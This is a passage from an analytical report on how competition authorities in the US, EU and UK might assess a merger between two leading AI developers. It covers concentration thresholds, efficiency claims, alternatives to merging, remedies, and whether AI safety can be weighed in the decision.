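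| Concentration | Agencies presume harm if the HHI rises by more than 100 and either ends above 1,800 or the merged firm has over 30% | Concerns are unlikely if the combined share is below 25%, the HHI ends below 1,000, or it rises by less than 250 (less than 150 if it ends above 2,000) | No fixed threshold |
| Who must prove harm? | The government, but high shares oblige the companies to produce evidence in reply | The Commission | The CMA |
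| What must a saving be? | Verifiable, specific to the merger, and large enough to prevent a loss of competition | Verifiable, specific to the merger, and of benefit to consumers | Timely, likely, and large enough to preserve rivalry |

The CMA can also accept a harmful merger if benefits to customers, such as lower prices or more innovation, outweigh the harm. In both the EU and the UK, an authority that wants to block a merger must find harm more likely than not. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026) do not require the Commission to quantify the harm in every case. The companies must prove the benefits they claim to the same standard of evidence that the Commission must meet for harm.

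The merger of East and West, with a combined share of 45% and a rise in the HHI from 2,750 to 3,650, would trigger the U.S. presumption and fall well outside the EU's safe harbours. Much smaller mergers can also trigger the U.S. presumption. In a market with an HHI above 2,000, a merger of two developers with 8% each would do so by adding 128 points, but it would be within an EU safe harbour because the combined share is only 16%. A merger of two developers with 13% each would have a combined share of 26% and add 338 points, so it would trigger the U.S. presumption and fall outside the EU's safe harbours.

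AI developers' shares change quickly. The European Commission normally uses current shares, but its *Guidelines on the assessment of horizontal mergers under the EC Council Regulation* (2004) allow it to adjust them for reasonably certain changes, such as exit or expansion. A data center that will open next spring might qualify, but a forecast that a developer's next model will be the best one probably would not.

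### One training run instead of two

The companies' most likely defence is that they will train one model where they used to train two. This would save money, but customers may get none of the saving. In the earlier example with three developers, this saving meant that a merger raised total welfare, but the price still rose from $5 to $6. An authority applying a test based on customers' interests would reject that merger, however much it saved on training. The 2004 EU guidelines, as reproduced by the DOJ, accordingly treat cuts in marginal cost as more likely to be relevant than cuts in fixed cost.

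The compute saving may also be small. Final training runs made up about 10% to 23% of R&D compute at the developers that Denain and Wu studied. If two equal developers cancelled one of their two final runs, they would save only 5% to 11% of their joint R&D compute. To claim a larger saving, they would have to identify the experiments they would stop.

Compass Lexecon (2023), a consultancy, objects that the Commission focuses too narrowly on short-run prices. Fixed-cost savings can affect how much capacity a firm builds, which affects later prices. This argument has some force for AI developers, because a merged firm that trains one model instead of two could use the freed chips to serve customers.

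Whether chips freed by a merger would benefit customers depends on demand. Suppose A and B each have capacity for 4 trillion tokens a day, serving a token costs nothing, and demand is P = 20 − Q, where Q is trillions of tokens a day. The price is then $12. If they merge and cancelling a training run frees enough chips to serve another trillion tokens a day, the merged firm will use them and the price will fall to $11. If demand is only P = 16 − Q, the price starts at $8 and the merged firm has no reason to sell more than the original 8 trillion tokens, so the freed chips don't benefit customers.

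Even with the stronger demand, the benefit is temporary. If new capacity costs $2 per million tokens, A and B would eventually have expanded to a combined 12 trillion tokens, at a price of $8 per million. The merged firm would stop at 9 trillion and keep charging $11. An authority would therefore need to know how soon the separate developers could have obtained more chips.

Savings in marginal cost are more likely to reach customers. A merged developer that expects more traffic may train a smaller model for longer, which makes each answer cheaper to produce. But either developer could do the same by growing without the merger, and in the earlier example this saving only reduced the price increase from 19% to 16%. East and West would need to cut their average marginal cost by 16% to keep the price at $15. The authority should therefore ask for engineering estimates of the cost per token at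 the traffic each developer expects alone and at the traffic they expect together.

The companies could also argue that pooling their researchers will produce a better model. If the merger didn't lower their costs, East and West's model would have to be worth $1.50 more per million tokens to buyers, or 10% of the price, to make up for the loss of competition. That improvement should be measured against the model customers would have had by then without the merger, which would probably also be better than today's.

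EU reviewers may become more receptive to claims that a merger has benefits. The Commission has long been able to approve a harmful merger because of its benefits but has never done so, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026). Under the draft, companies can present a "theory of benefit" that includes gains in innovation. Macfarlanes' *Unpacking the European Commission's draft new Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026) notes that later benefits carry less weight, especially if they are speculative. The draft would therefore discount the benefits of a promised AI model that does not yet exist. Proof that a merger will make research cheaper is also not enough to justify it, because in Motta and Tarantino's economic model a merged firm can do more research and still charge higher prices.

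### Could the developers save as much without merging?

A saving doesn't count in favour of a merger if the companies could get it in a less harmful way. Clifford Chance's *The draft EU merger assessment guidelines* (2026) explains that the Commission disregards a benefit if a less anticompetitive alternative is "realistic and attainable". The firm considers this too strict and would ask whether the companies were likely to achieve the benefit without merging. The two tests could lead to different results for AI developers, because two rivals could sign a contract for joint research but might well refuse to show each other their best methods.

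Motta and Tarantino compare mergers with agreements under which firms cooperate on investment but continue to set their own prices. Buyers do better under the agreement if it brings the same savings as the merger. The table shows this for the earlier example of two developers that sell different models and charge $6 when they compete.

| Reduction in the cost of research | Price with joint research | Price after a merger |
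|---|---|---|
| None | $6.00 | $7.07 |
| 25% | $5.88 | $7.00 |
| 50% | $5.60 | $6.86 |
| 80% | $3.71 | $6.00 |

These prices assume that the partners choose research and prices at the same time. If they agree on research first, they will do slightly less of it, because lower costs would make them compete harder on price. With a 50% saving, the price would then be $5.88, still almost a dollar less than after a merger.

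Another alternative to a merger is licensing. B could stop training and use A's model, and the effect on price would depend on how B pays. Suppose A and B sell the same product at $6. If B pays a fixed annual fee, the price stays at $6. If B instead pays A $3 per million tokens, B's marginal cost rises from $2 to $5 and the price rises to $7, halfway to the $8 that a merger would bring. Both kinds of licence remove an independent developer of new models, so licensing protects current prices better than it protects innovation.

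Sharing compute does less damage to research competition. Google and SpaceXAI already rent capacity to Anthropic while training competing models. Two developers could lease a data center together and divide the chips, which would save money through bulk purchases or because their demand peaks at different times of day.

Developers in the United States have had to judge the legal risks of such agreements with little guidance. At the end of the previous administration, the DOJ and FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for views on a replacement that might cover joint licensing and information sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Merging companies could argue that this uncertainty makes cooperation unrealistic. They would be more convincing if they showed that they had tried to negotiate an agreement.

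### A sequence for reviewers

An economist should test Cournot's assumptions before running the model, because a predicted price is hard to ignore once it is in the case file. The table lists evidence that an authority could request from the merging companies and, where its powers allow, from their rivals.

| Question | Documents and data | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does capacity limit sales? | Compute contracts, delivery schedules, quotes for short-term chips | A developer could cheaply rent enough chips to serve its rivals' customers |
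| Does the first condition hold? | Revenue shares, accounts that separate marginal from average cost, sales before and after price changes | A developer's share and its margin over marginal cost add up to more than 100% |
| Does the second condition hold? | Server logs at different loads, suppliers' volume discounts, planning papers that link model size to expected traffic | Marginal cost falls with output too steeply to pass the markup test |

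The authority should repeat the markup test at the companies' planned post-merger output, since a developer that passes today can fail once it grows.

If both conditions hold and capacity limits sales, the simulation should be considered alongside other evidence, without special weight. Under the EU draft, quantitative and qualitative evidence have equal standing. When economic analyses conflict, the Commission tries to support its choice between them with company documents and the views of other market participants. The consultancy Oxera (2026) asked the Commission for more guidance on the limits of its economic tools, including merger simulation. A reviewer can provide some of that guidance by stating which assumption most affects the result.

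If the slope of marginal cost is uncertain, the reviewer should report a range. For East and West, a reviewer who is confident that marginal cost falls no more than 60% as fast as the price, but doesn't know whether rivals can expand, should report a price increase of 1.2% to 5%. Averaging the two figures would hide that the 5% figure depends on a shortage of chips. If the range includes both price rises and price falls, the reviewer can't tell from the simulation whether the merger would raise or lower the price.

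If a condition fails, the software will usually still produce a price. An economist who knew every demand and cost curve and had checked for other equilibria might be able to defend that price. An authority will rarely know that much, so it should leave the Cournot result out of its decision and study the competition between the two developers directly.

The most useful figure is the fraction of one merging developer's departing customers who would choose the other. Records of lost contracts and of usage after an outage or price change can help estimate it. Under the formula that Nocke and Schutz cite from Werden, two equal developers with markups of $3 per million tokens would each need to save $2 per million tokens if 40% of departing customers went to the merger partner, but only 33 cents if 10% did. The authority should collect the same records for the other leading developers. The government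 weakened its case against Oracle by not doing this for SAP.

Next, the authority should find out how soon the remaining developers could take on more customers. A signed contract for chips is better evidence than an announcement, especially if the developer can't cancel it. Research plans can show whether the merging companies are working on the same capabilities and whether one has brought forward a release because of the other. The authority should also ask which projects the merged firm would end.

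The prospect of a developer leaving the frontier can support either side. The companies may argue that one of them would leave without the merger, so customers lose nothing from it. Annual losses don't prove this if the developer's investors expect to fund several more years of losses. A failed funding round and an unsuccessful search for other buyers would be better evidence. Macfarlanes expects the Commission to look closely at whether someone else would have bought the target.

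The authority may also fear that the merged firm will drive a rival out, as in Ramos and Wollmann's model. Under the EU draft, harm to rivals from a merger's efficiencies can't by itself be a reason for concern. The Commission would have to show that the merger, by driving the rival out, would significantly impede competition and could therefore harm customers. It would not need to prove or measure that harm in every case.

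### The case for presuming harm

A reviewer who can't rely on a simulation may fall back on the HHI. Nocke and Whinston give that approach a firmer basis. They find that the change in the HHI is a good guide to the cost saving a merger needs to avoid harming consumers, and that the level of the HHI adds little. They also argue that the thresholds the United States used before 2023 were probably too lenient.

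Their reasoning is easy to reproduce for a merger of two equal developers in Cournot's model. If each has a market share s and the elasticity of demand is e, the merger must reduce marginal cost by a fraction s/(e − s) to keep the price from rising. The merger raises the HHI by 20,000 × s². The table combines these two formulas.

| Rise in HHI | Share of each developer | Saving needed, elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 1.5 |
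|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 200 | 10% | 25% | 11% | 7% |
| 900 | 21.2% | 74% | 27% | 16% |

At an elasticity of 1.5, the current U.S. threshold of 100 points corresponds to a required saving of 5%, which is about the most that Nocke and Whinston would expect from a typical merger. Demand for AI may be less elastic in the short run, which would make the required savings much larger.

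The screen does not depend on quantity competition alone, since Nocke and Whinston find a similar pattern when firms set prices for different products. Without that finding, this support would seem circular when Cournot's conditions are in doubt. The screen would mislead if marginal cost fell steeply enough for a merger to lower the price without synergies, but this looks unlikely for two leading developers.

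A presumption also gives the companies a reason to produce evidence that only they have, such as their cost per token and their research plans. And a mistaken approval is hard to reverse once the merged company has combined two research teams and stopped training one of the models.

### The case against

Snyder (2026), in *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*, examined 41 deals that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft began between January 2024 and June 2026. The DOJ and FTC did not sue to block any of them under merger law, although Snyder thinks the new theories in the 2023 guidelines applied to many of them. The agencies also brought no case against a series of acquisitions, even though Alphabet alone made eight related to AI.

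Snyder's main explanation is that the theories don't match the proof courts want. Economic models show that a technology merger can do harm under certain conditions, but the agencies often can't tell at the time of the deal whether those conditions will arise. In monopolization cases, they can point to what a company has already done. In the search case against Google, for example, the court relied on a record of exclusive contracts and their effects.

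The argument is persuasive for the acquisition of a small startup that might one day challenge a large platform. It applies less well to a merger of two leading AI developers, which already have customers, prices and market shares. Snyder targets the guidelines on potential competition, entrenchment, serial acquisitions and platforms, not the presumption based on concentration. Because the agencies filed no cases, we don't know how a court would have ruled.

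If an authority can't predict that a merger will slow research, the companies will also struggle to prove that it will produce a better model. The outcome then depends largely on who bears the burden of proof.

A stronger objection is that market shares may be a poor guide to future competition in AI. Three different developers had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. An authority also has to define the market before it can calculate shares and apply a presumption. Macfarlanes reads the EU draft as giving less weight to shares and the HHI than the 2004 guidelines do. Another objection is that investors may put less money into new developers if they can't expect to sell them.

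These points favour a presumption that companies can rebut with evidence and that covers fewer mergers than the thresholds alone would. It is easiest to justify when both developers sell leading models and regularly win customers from each other. Concern about startup investment is strongest for small targets, which the EU draft treats separately through an "innovation shield". According to Clifford Chance, the Commission would not normally object to a merger where one company's research project overlaps with the other's existing business if their combined market share is below 40% and at least three other firms have independent projects. It would also generally accept the purchase of a startup by a company that is not the largest in the market. Reed Smith adds that the buyer must not be a "gatekeeper", the EU's legal term for certain very large platforms.

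### Remedies

Authorities can usually approve a merger with changes instead of blocking it or approving it as proposed. Companies can offer the European Commission changes that preserve competition, and it may prohibit the deal if they offer nothing adequate (European Commission, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that the Commission approved more than 99% of the cases it reviewed over the past ten years, 95% of them without conditions.

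The most direct remedy is to create a replacement competitor. Suppose East keeps West's researchers but sells West's model, customers and chip contracts to a new company. If the new company can serve a million tokens for $13.50, as West did, the price returns to $15. If its marginal cost is $14.50, the price is $15.20 and the remedy undoes only about half of the merger's price increase. If its marginal cost is above $15.375, 14% more than West's, it can't profitably sell anything.

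Such a company would also need researchers and training capacity to develop new models. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 as its leading model after four months, so a buyer that received only a finished model would soon have little to sell. Suppliers might also have to agree to the transfer of the compute contracts. If East wants West mainly for its researchers, East may abandon the deal if a remedy gives them to someone else.

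If competitors lack the capacity to expand, an authority can have the merged firm lease them chips, much as NMa made Nuon auction electricity capacity. When North and South are sold out, the merger of East and West raises the price by 5%. If the merged firm leased them enough chips to serve 0.75 trillion tokens a day at their usual cost, the increase would fall to 2.5%. More chips would not reduce it further, because neither competitor would want to sell more at that price. The remaining increase comes from the loss of West as a competitor, which the lease doesn't reverse.

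Promises about future behaviour are harder to enforce. A cap on the price per token does little to limit what customers pay if the next model uses twice as many tokens for a task, or if the developer can put its best features in a new product outside the cap. Shareholdings may be easier to deal with. Under the EU draft, a merging company's minority stake in a competitor can raise concerns, and the Commission could require its sale. Stakes below 5% would normally not raise concerns unless they came with additional rights. The draft could matter if a cloud company with a stake in one developer wanted to buy another.

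### Can an authority consider AI safety?

Price models leave out the risk that developers will release dangerous models too soon because they are racing each other. A merger could ease that pressure. Suppose East delays a model for a month of extra safety tests and loses 100 customers, 30 of them to West. If East owned West, the merged firm would lose only 70. But it would still be racing North and South, and it would have more reason to raise prices because it would keep the customers who switched from East to West. A merger that does more to slow the race between two developers is therefore also likely to raise their prices more.

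Training one model instead of two also changes how failures spread. Suppose each developer's model has an independent 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and the merged firm's single model would have the same chance. If one flawed model is enough to cause a disaster, merging cuts the risk from about 2% to 1%. If the worst outcome is both developers' customers relying on flawed models at once, merging raises the risk from 0.01% to 1%. The merged firm might spend more on tests, but one fewer company could find its mistakes or offer a replacement. The merged firm would also have more influence over governments and businesses that rely on its models.

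U.S. merger law gives an authority little room to weigh these effects separately from competition. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that broader social or economic benefits could not justify an anticompetitive bank merger. In 1978 it rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would make buildings unsafe. The second case concerned an agreement between competitors rather than a merger, but the same objection would apply to merging AI developers who claimed that less competition would make them more careful. The government can review foreign purchases for national security under separate rules.

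Safety can count as part of quality if customers value it, so a merger could benefit them by making models more reliable or harm them by weakening competition to build safer models. Harm to people who aren't customers is harder to account for. According to Clifford Chance, the EU draft allows the Commission to consider benefits outside the market if they reach all consumers, as environmental improvements do. A lower risk of catastrophe might qualify, but the companies would have to verify it and show that it depended on the merger.

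The Commission also writes in the draft that merger control helps maintain "a balance of power that is essential to democratic societies". Macfarlanes reads the draft's opening statements about wider policy as context, not as rules for deciding individual cases. EU governments have more direct powers. They can block a merger or attach conditions to protect public security and other legitimate interests, if the measures are proportionate and don't discriminate, but they can't approve a merger that the Commission has prohibited. An EU government could therefore use a safety concern to block a merger of AI developers, but not to overturn a prohibition.

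UK ministers can sometimes block a merger, or allow one despite competition concerns. Buyers of AI companies must often notify the government under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, and ministers can block these purchases. Under separate public-interest powers, the government allowed Lloyds to buy the bank HBOS in 2008 despite competition concerns, after adding financial stability to the list of interests it could consider. Ministers would probably have to add AI safety to that list before they could allow a merger on that ground. They would also have to ask whether the developers could share safety research, or follow common testing rules, while remaining competitors.
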